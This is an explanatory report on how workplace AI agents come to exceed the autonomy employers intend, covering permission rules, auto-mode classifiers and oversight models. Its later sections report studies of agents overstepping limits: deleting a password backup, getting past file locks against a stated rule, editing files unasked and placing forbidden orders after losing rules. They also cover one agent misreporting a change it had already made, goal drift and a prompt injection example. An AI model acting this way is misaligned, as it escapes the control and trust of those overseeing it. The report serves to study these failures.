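# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems at work, and the gap between intended and deployed autonomy

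## What autonomy and human oversight mean at work

Human oversight of AI at work means people monitor systems that act without step-by-step instructions, and correct or stop them when something goes wrong. These systems range from software that orders supplies to robots that carry pallets. Employers normally limit what a system may do by itself, but in use it does not always stay within those limits. The autonomy gap is the difference between the freedom an employer meant to give a system and the freedom it exercises.

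In an invented example, a factory uses an AI agent to keep spare parts in stock. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, email, databases or a browser. The factory's agent reads stock levels and maintenance records. The head of maintenance has written three rules for it: it may draft any order, it may place orders of up to 500 euros by itself, and it may not change the date a machine is due for service. A maintenance planner approves larger orders and reads the agent's log.

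### Capability, authorisation, settings and behaviour

People at the factory mean different things by what the agent "can do". The engineer who chose the underlying model means its capability. The model can fill in an order for any sum, and could rearrange the whole service calendar if someone gave it access. The head of maintenance means what the agent is authorised to do, which is set by the three rules. The IT administrator means what the settings allow. She gave the agent the same purchasing account as a human buyer, with a ceiling of 5,000 euros, and both read and write access to the maintenance calendar, because the software has no read-only option. The planner means what the log shows the agent did last month. It placed 140 orders without anyone's approval, six of them above 500 euros, and postponed the service of one press by two weeks because a seal had not arrived.

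All four answers are true, but the autonomy gap depends on only two of them. Intended autonomy is what the instructions from the provider (the company that sells the agent) and the employer's written authorisation allow the system to do without a person. Deployed autonomy is what the system does without a person once in use. The gap in last month's log is therefore six orders and one press. If the provider's manual included an instruction to have a person approve the first order from any new supplier, that instruction would also limit intended autonomy, even if the head of maintenance had never read it.

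The settings show how the gap between intended and deployed autonomy could arise, and where one could arise later. If no expensive part had run out last month, the log would contain no order above 500 euros, but the account would still have accepted one for 4,900 euros.

The gap between intended and deployed autonomy can't be defined more precisely than the authorisation itself. For example, the agent might place two 400-euro orders with the same supplier on the same morning, each within the spending limit but together above it. The head of maintenance probably never considered this case, so there may be no fact about what she intended until someone asks her.

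Discussions of the autonomy gap often bring up a different gap, between what a model can do and what it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, introduces the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 99.9 per cent of working turns ended within about 42 minutes. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how hard a task is for a human, not how long the model runs. An employer cannot infer the autonomy gap from an overhang. The factory's agent, for example, could be using a small fraction of its capability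 and still be moving service dates without permission.

### Three kinds of workplace system

The purchasing agent is a software agent that acts for a business. Autonomous machines that move among workers, such as warehouse robots, raise the same problem but leave less time to react. A supervisor can cancel a wrong order the next morning, but has to stop a robot before it collides with something. With these machines, the gap between intended and deployed autonomy might be a robot taking a short cut through an aisle that the manufacturer's instructions reserve for pedestrians.

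Some automated systems make decisions about workers, such as sorting job applications, allocating shifts or scoring performance. A gap between their intended and deployed autonomy can arise without any change to the software. For example, an employer might authorise a system to rank applicants but leave every rejection to a recruiter. If the recruiter has one afternoon to review 300 applications and opens only the top 20, the system in effect rejects the other 280, although nobody decided to give it that power.

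### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, the scheme adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper names each level after the user's remaining role.

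| Level and user's role | What the person does | The factory agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the work, calls on the agent for single steps, and approves any action it suggests | The planner writes the order and has the agent look up the part number |
| 2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, edits its work, and can take over at any point | Planner and agent divide the reorder list, and the planner keeps the expensive items |
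| 3, consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks, and requests changes without taking over | The agent plans the month's orders and asks what matters most in a new pump supplier |
| 4, approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs sign-off | The agent orders cheap parts alone and asks the planner to approve the rest |
| 5, observer | Reads the activity log and has an emergency off-switch, with no other control | The agent orders everything, and the planner reads about it afterwards |

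The consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) roles are the easiest to confuse, because in both the agent asks the user questions. Feng and colleagues separate them by who does the thinking. A level 3 agent asks what a report should achieve, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. They warn that a user who has little to do but approve may stop reading the requests. They also point out that if a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to produce a risky result, its risk is close to that of a level 5 agent.

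On this scale, the head of maintenance intended level 4 for orders. For orders between 500 and 5,000 euros, the agent has been running at level 5, which nobody chose. The service calendar does not fit on the scale, because she wanted the agent to have no autonomy there. A single label for a whole agent hides such differences, so it makes more sense to give a level to each type of action.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and describe it at all five levels of autonomy. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. Only the points at which the user gets involved change between levels. They also separate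 autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

These are sketches, not experiments, but they show that a capable model does not have to run alone. An employer who buys a stronger model need not loosen the approval rules because of it. It is less clear whether the level of autonomy is easy to choose in practice. Feng and colleagues grant that capability and surroundings influence autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the separation between capability and autonomy, but finds no systematic account in the literature of how to raise or lower an agent's autonomy by technical means.

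The word "design" is also harder to apply when a company runs an agent it built on another company's platform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. It found that on the platforms businesses use to build their own agents, the AI assistance works at level 1 or 2 while an employee is setting the agent up. Once the agent is live, an incoming email or a changed database entry can trigger it, and it then often runs at levels 3 to 5 with no person involved in the task. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. The employee who configured such an agent may well remember the careful, interactive tool they used during setup. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents. Their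 findings therefore show what the products permit, but they did not measure how often companies use that freedom. Anthropic's data suggest, though, that people approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience.

An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to name. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which score how well an agent completes tasks. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead score the agent's code without running it. That comes closer to measuring what the settings permit, but Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how agent and user interact. They propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then letting a standby user approve, advise and finally collaborate, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least user involvement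 needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level.

This proposal seems to make an agent's autonomy level depend partly on its capability again. An agent that fails on its own because it lacks skill could be placed at the same level as one that stops because it is designed to ask. An employer already running a system can get more direct evidence from its log, if the log records who approved what.

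### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight often distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They locate the boundary between the two on an older automation scale, where the computer acts if the human approves at one step and acts unless the human vetoes in time at the next. They argue that this is a change of kind, although it looks like one more small increment on the scale.

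A permission prompt is a request by which an agent asks a person to approve one action. Suppose a factory's software uses one to ask the planner for approval before it sends an 800-euro order for a part. If she is ill and nobody answers, the order waits and the part doesn't arrive. If the software instead sends orders at five o'clock unless she cancels them, every order goes out while she is away, even if nobody has checked it. The two arrangements look much alike to her on a normal day because she sees the same screen and the same orders.

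By the same test, the recruiter in the hiring case is at best on the loop for the 280 applicants whose files she never opens, and only if she could still step in. Their rejections go through with no contribution from her, even though she appears to be in the loop because no one gets an interview without her.

Baum and Laux also distinguish people on the loop by when they act. The planner might set limits before the agent starts, as with the 500-euro rule, watch orders as they go out, or read the log every Friday and tighten the settings for the following week. Only someone watching as orders go out can stop a particular order, so the Friday review can protect only the next week's budget.

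Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is always a form of being on the loop: the overseer must be ready and able to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. On their account, a person who has to click "approve" on every order is part of the process, and she oversees nothing if she clicks without judging. Many employers would call that approval step their oversight. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but warn that running a process can make her lose the critical distance she needs to oversee it. Whatever one makes of their terminology, an answered permission prompt shows that a person was there but not whether she checked anything.

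### Provider, deployer and supervisor

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides responsibility between two main parties. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the provider as the company, person or public body that builds or commissions an AI system and supplies it to others or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company that sells the purchasing agent is its provider, and the factory is its deployer. If the factory had commissioned the agent and put it to work under its own name, it would be both.

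The autonomy the provider intends is close to what the Act calls the "intended purpose", which comes from sales materials and technical documentation as well as the instructions for use. A brochure that shows the agent rescheduling machine services may therefore make that use part of the intended purpose, even though this factory forbids it. The employer's narrower rule still sets the limit on intended autonomy, but the seller cannot know about the rule unless someone tells it. Staufer and colleagues describe the reverse problem, that the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

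The supervisor is the person the employer assigns to oversee the system, which in the factory is the planner. (EU machinery law uses the word more narrowly, for autonomous mobile machines.) The supervisor may not be the "user" in the five levels, because Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the user, and that can be another AI system. If a stock-monitoring program triggers the purchasing agent and a second program approves its orders, the agent has an approver and is therefore at level 4, even though no human has seen the request or the orders.

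In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also start with assignment. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which the organisation designates particular people, trains them, and gives them the means to monitor and intervene. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also doubt that one person is enough, and argue for at least three layers. At the factory, the planner would correct single orders as they come up, someone else would review months of orders together and adjust the agent, and a compliance officer would check that the company meets its legal and contractual duties. Each of the six large orders could have looked reasonable to a busy planner, but someone who compared a month of orders with the 500-euro rule would have been more likely to notice that the account's ceiling was wrong.

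## How AI agents come to be given more freedom than planned

The factory's purchasing agent had too much freedom from its first day, because its account accepted orders ten times larger than the written rule allowed. Tight settings can also loosen gradually, as people make small choices that each save a little time. This is easiest to follow in programming agents, because Anthropic has published data on the permissions people give its agent, Claude Code.

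### From a permission prompt to a standing rule

Suppose the factory's IT administrator uses Claude Code to maintain a script that imports stock levels every night. The agent works mostly by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. In manual mode it stops before most commands that could change something and shows her a permission prompt. On the first morning she reads every prompt. By the end of the week she has approved the same harmless command, the one that starts the import script, forty times.

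She decides to write a standing rule so that the agent stops asking for permission. A rule that names the exact command would be safest, but the agent keeps changing the end of the command to test different files, and each change would bring the prompt back. So she permits any command that begins with "python", the program that runs her script. She meant to approve one import, but the rule lets the agent run any Python script, including one it wrote a minute ago. The agent can now do nearly anything a script can do from her account.

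Months later, in the same folder, she asks the agent to correct some wrong entries in the maintenance calendar. It writes and runs a short script that changes 200 service dates. She would have wanted to see the changes first, but no prompt appears because the rule from the spring still applies.

This story is invented, but Claude Code's permissions do work this way. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the product's documentation as of May 2026, permission to edit files ends with the session, while a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command is permanent for that project. Anthropic's October version shows a typical prompt, for running a set of tests, with four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; or no. Two of these answers reduce future supervision, and users are usually in the middle of something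 else when they choose them.

Users sometimes allow more than they realize. In the blog post *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a user describes choosing "don't ask again" the first time the agent ran a command through PowerShell, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Claude Code saved a rule that allows every PowerShell command. According to the October documentation, the option now appears only if the prompt can show everything that choosing it would allow. That should help, but a user who sees "pwsh *" still has to know what it permits.

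Even the supplier can write a rule that is too broad. A sample configuration in Anthropic's May documentation included a rule allowing any command that starts with "git" and ends with "main". Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, has an option that makes it run any other program the user specifies. By October, Claude Code displayed a warning at start-up about rules of this form.

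Careful rules take work and may not stop the prompts. Another blog post, *Stop asking me* (2026), describes templates with more than 80 narrow rules, which failed because the agent often chains several commands into one line. The blogger concluded that Claude Code was checking the whole line against each rule. According to Anthropic's May documentation, Claude Code checks each part separately but always prompts for a line that changes folder and then runs git, as the blogger's example does. Whichever explanation is right, the blogger spent a week testing different ways of writing the rules before giving up on them. A less patient user would probably have written one broad rule on the first day.

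A company can also store its rules alongside a project's code, so that every developer receives them. Colleagues then don't have to answer the same prompts, but they can inherit a broad rule without knowing why it was written.

It is harder to tell how inattentive people are when they approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic suspects that many people click by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would approve too. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they can be critical. However, a person may reject a plan simply because they want a better one, so the rejection rates for plans and prompts don't measure the same thing.

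### How permissions change with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study looked at how people's supervision changes as they gain experience. It used data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and from the public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. The API data was a sample of 998,481 single actions, which the researchers could not join into sessions. A Claude model made the classifications that needed judgement, such as how complex a task was, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

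Researchers measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

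The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that more capable models were not the only cause. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed too. The time an agent works unsupervised is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

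This is plausible, but the increase in automatic approval may partly reflect which users stayed rather than how individuals changed. The study counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn approvals off from the start.

The interruptions are also weaker evidence of supervision than they appear. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, says that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. In some of those turns, someone will have been watching closely and seen no reason to step in. But when people did interrupt, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent)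 or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). People who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work, but they may not be checking whether the agent is allowed to do it.

On the API, human involvement fell as tasks grew more complex, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A human was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifying model sometimes labelled actions as involving a human when none was involved.

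### The settings data of June 2026

Anthropic published figures on users' settings in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. As of June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written by hand a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

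Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command outright and another 43 per cent allow programs such as Python to run any code, which it considers essentially equivalent. It does not make clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything, but if they are percentages of the people who wrote rules, just under half did.

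These numbers measure how much freedom users grant, not how often that freedom exceeds what an employer authorised. A developer who turns the checks off inside an isolated test machine is using that mode as Anthropic recommends, but the company does not report how many sessions ran on such machines. It also did not compare users' settings with their employers' written rules. The IT administrator's "python" rule would count towards the 49.5 per cent whether or not the factory had approved it. Anthropic was also arguing for a new product setting, and its case is stronger if manual approval looks worse.

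### When the supplier changes the default

In auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who answers permission prompts. This second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or outside the user's request. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the feature began as a research preview that users had to switch on. On 14 August 2026 it became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. By late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive command-line sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration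 for US health-privacy law.

A company that did nothing would therefore have had a different arrangement in the autumn than in the spring. If its written policy required developers to approve the agent's commands, that policy stopped matching the default on 14 August. Users got a notice in the product, and Anthropic promised to email Enterprise plan administrators before the change reached them.

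Whether auto mode gave an agent more freedom depends on how its user worked before. If the user ran it with all checks off, a classifier can now block its actions. Auto mode also sets aside broad rules like the IT administrator's, so her calendar script would have gone to the classifier. But for someone who used to read every prompt, the agent now does far more without a person's approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

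More autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. It did worse in an earlier internal test, where it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its August data concern only Claude Code, while the October change covers apps that people use for other kinds of work.

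The new default also reduces another form of oversight, the agent's stops to ask for clarification. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In the February study, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic described such stops as an important kind of oversight.

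Administrators could override the new default through managed settings, which individual users cannot change. But controlling the starting mode does not stop users from switching modes during a session.

| What an administrator can do | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set manual mode as the starting mode | New sessions begin with prompts | The user can switch to auto mode with a keystroke |
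| Disable auto mode | Nobody can hand approvals to the classifier | Users can still start a session with checks off |
| Disable the mode that skips checks | Nobody can turn off all prompts at once | Standing rules still suppress many prompts |
| Accept only the administrator's own rules | Staff cannot add broad permissions | The administrator's rules may be too broad |
| Require a prompt for named commands | The prompt appears even in auto mode | The agent may run the same program in a form the rule does not match |

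Defaults can also change which model an agent uses. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced that from 26 August new models for its programming assistant would be on by default. Previously, administrators had to enable each one. GitHub gave four weeks' notice and a single opt-out. A company that authorised an agent after testing it with one model may now find its staff using another, although the change does not affect which actions need approval.

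Suppliers can also leave the decision to the customer. In July 2026, Anthropic let Claude send email and change calendar entries in Microsoft 365. According to its *Release notes*, an administrator had to consent to the new permissions and enable them before anyone could use them, so an employer that ignored the announcement kept the old limits.

### Deployment overhang and the case for more freedom

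Anthropic sees something different in its February data: a deployment overhang, meaning that agents get less freedom than they could handle. One piece of evidence is that turn length grew steadily as people kept finding more for existing models to do. Another is that, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

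The staff figures show that less intervention went along with better results, but not that it caused them. The models and the product were improving over the same months, which alone would leave people with less to correct. The comparison with METR's five-hour estimate has another weakness besides the one Anthropic points out, since few employers would say an agent can handle a job it fails half the time. There is probably an overhang, but these data don't show how large it is.

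The same agent can have too little freedom for one task and more than intended for another. The IT administrator had to approve a harmless command forty times, and the way she fixed this later let the agent change 200 service dates without anyone seeing the changes. Giving the agent more freedom to run the import script and less to change the calendar would have served her better in both cases.

People disagree mainly about what oversight to require. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it matters more whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents that run for hours, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the way users respond to repeated prompts supports it. If people had to approve every action, they would face a great many prompts, and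 those under pressure would approve them without reading or look for a way round them.

But this argument against approving every action leaves open whether a person should approve some of them, and the customers in Vorwerck's account still approve particular kinds of work themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each step when the agent touches live infrastructure. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs several sessions at once but personally reviews anything the agent writes about a colleague's code. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The supplier chose these success stories, so they show that such habits are workable but not how common they are.

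Deciding how much approval an employer can safely give up requires knowing how often uninterrupted turns contained something the employer had not authorised, which turn lengths and interruption rates do not measure.

### Evidence from other occupations

All the usage figures so far come from one supplier, Anthropic, and most describe programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in the February study's API sample, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. People in those fields may be slower to stop requiring approvals, but if they do, they will find it harder to notice what went wrong.

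Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a partial view of other occupations. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model inferred each user's occupation where it could. The largest groups after software workers were in business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20 per cent of sessions. An instruction from someone the model rated an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This fits the February finding that experienced people give the agent more freedom, although expertise in a task differs from experience with the tool. The study does not break down approval settings by occupation.

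Agents for office work are also spreading. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reports that the vast majority of its office agent's use comes from outside engineering, where people mostly use it for work around their main tasks, such as project updates and presentations. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and later made auto mode their default.

Anthropic's February study also cites outside evidence, a 2025 survey of practitioners in which Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and human-supervised. That suggests less autonomy than the Claude Code figures do, but the survey was done before the defaults changed in 2026. Neither the survey nor Staufer and colleagues' index of agents measures how often an accountant or a recruiter turns approvals off. An employer can partly find this out for its own staff, at least with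 Claude Code, which lists every standing rule in force and the settings file it came from.

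## Why AI agents depart from their instructions

Loose permissions let an agent exceed its authorisation, but they don't explain why it does so. The factory's purchasing agent was able to postpone a press's service because it had write access to the maintenance calendar, but something else must have led it to break the rule on service dates.

The agent may have made an error, such as mistaking the live calendar for a planning copy. It may have misread an instruction. For example, if the planner had asked it to keep the calendar realistic while parts were late, it could have taken that as permission to move the date. Or it may have pursued the wrong goal, such as a calendar with no overdue services, and moved the date even though it had the rule.

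The remedy depends on why the agent departed from its instructions. Better labels make a mistake less likely, and a backup makes it easier to undo. If the agent misread the rule, clearer wording helps, and so does having the agent ask first. But if it had the rule, understood it and moved the date anyway, a clearer rule will probably change little, and the factory should remove the agent's write access or change the model.

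Anthropic's engineers make similar distinctions when they explain what auto mode has to block. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach, perhaps because it takes a shared system for a test system. An overeager agent understands the user's aim but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent can also follow hostile text planted by someone else, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this last behavior in practice at the time. Anthropic's examples of overeager behavior, taken from its internal log, include an agent that deleted shared copies of code after misinterpreting an instruction and one that tried to restructure a live database.

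A log entry rarely shows why an agent departed from its instructions. A more direct check is to state the limit plainly, repeat the task and see whether the agent still exceeds it.

### Limits nobody stated

People rarely list everything an agent should leave alone, so the agent has to guess. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four programming agents in the illustration deleted the backup.

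Qu and colleagues tested how much an explicit limit helps by giving Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. When the agent ran on the model GLM-4.6, it exceeded its scope in 17.1 per cent of tasks without stated limits and in none with them. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, it exceeded its scope in 15.8 per cent of tasks without stated limits and 3.9 per cent with them.

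Qu and colleagues treat these differences as an upper bound because they assembled the 76 tasks by hand. Stating the limits made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 in a larger set that also varied the wording, files and other features at random. Explicit limits probably help most where the task itself gives few clues about what is off limits.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 recordings of real programming sessions partway and had a second model play the user and simulate the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to change a file that turned out to be locked. The three models tested tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs.

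This is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the runs after adding a rule to the project's instructions that locked files must not be changed. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not break the rule in 100 runs. Their earlier behaviour was mostly due to the lack of a written rule, although a true violation rate of about 3 per cent is still compatible with this result. The third model, Kimi K3, still broke the rule in 13 runs.

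In another scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change. Some of these edits were trivial, and a human checker disagreed with the automatic judge on three of ten sampled runs because the agent had changed only comments or notes. Across all three scenarios, about seven in ten runs received the lowest possible score for overreach.

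### Training that rewards finishing

The 13 violations by Kimi K3 need another explanation, because the agent had the rule. In one run, it described the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. The agent seems more likely to have had a wrong goal than to have misread the rule.

One possible cause is the way developers train agents. They let a model attempt many tasks and strengthen the behaviour that earned a good score. If the score depends only on whether the task got done, a run that finished by crossing a limit scores as well as one that stayed within it, and better than one that stopped to ask. A model trained this way may learn to treat any obstacle as part of the problem to solve. Many tests of ability also ignore how the agent completed the task. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can destroy live passwords and still get full marks.

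There is little evidence that training on long tasks causes agents to depart from their instructions. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, reported that the model was excessively proactive and speculated that this training was responsible. Lim and Neo's results fit that description, but they did not compare versions of the model trained in different ways, so they can't show that training was the cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) claims only that persistence helps long-running models solve difficult problems and also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

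An employer can't change how a model was trained, so if an agent breaks a plainly worded rule in even a few runs, the dependable remedy is to make the forbidden action impossible for that agent.

### Rules that fade in long sessions

An agent may also follow a rule early in a session and break it later. *Governance Decay* (2026), a paper on safety rules in long sessions, distinguishes two causes. The rule may still be in the text the model works from but have less influence as that text grows, or the software may have deleted the rule when it summarised the session.

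Researchers have studied the first as goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. Each agent had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails that argued for the opposite aim but did not order it to change. The drift score was how far the share of budget invested in line with the goal fell below that of an agent under no pressure. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score was 0.2.

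All four models drifted to some degree over 20 runs per setting. When the instructions merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift considerably. Drift also went along with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the session.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted.

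They also gave agents a temporary goal and told them to return to the main one once a threshold was reached, much as a planner might lift the spending limit during a shutdown week. Most of the newer models detected that the temporary phase had ended, but several did not fully return to the main goal.

Programming agents may follow instructions less consistently. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure. Agents readily abandoned rules that conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to break rules that supported those values. An employer who checks only the first hour of a session could miss later violations.

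### Rules lost in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the software usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. The model then loses any rule that someone typed into the conversation unless the summary repeats it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real programming sessions before the model wrote a summary. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that the model writes down what is needed to continue the task, and that the task can continue without the instructions about what not to do.

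The losses add up because each summary builds on the last. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software's instructions were to keep constraints. But the cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues also didn't measure whether agents in the real sessions later broke the lost instructions.

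*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that step in 1,800 simulated runs with five models. The runs varied in whether the agent's summary contained its limits and whether the forbidden action was technically possible. The agent always had a permitted way to do the task. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised that had a real effect in the simulation, with 300 runs in each cell.

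| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

Urgent deadlines mattered much less, raising the overall rate from 14.5 to 17.7 per cent. In one of the later tasks, which closely resembles the factory's, the agent was allowed to prepare a purchase but not to place a binding order. It placed the order in 20 of 25 runs when the summary left out that limit, and never when the summary kept it.

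Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their results show what agents do after losing a rule but don't measure how often agents lose one. Multiplying their 80 per cent by Salle and colleagues' 36.8 per cent would mean little, because the models and tasks were too different.

An agent that has lost a rule needs it restored, because it can't obey or disobey an instruction it can no longer read. The factory should keep its 500-euro limit in standing instructions that the software reloads after every summary, rather than in a chat message. Lowering the account's ceiling to 500 euros would also protect against the loss of the rule, as the left-hand column of the table suggests.

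### Hostile text

Agents also read text that their employers did not write. Suppose a supplier's price list contains a line telling any AI agent to confirm the order at once to secure a discount. The purchasing agent receives both the planner's request and the price list as text, so it may treat the supplier's line as another instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection.

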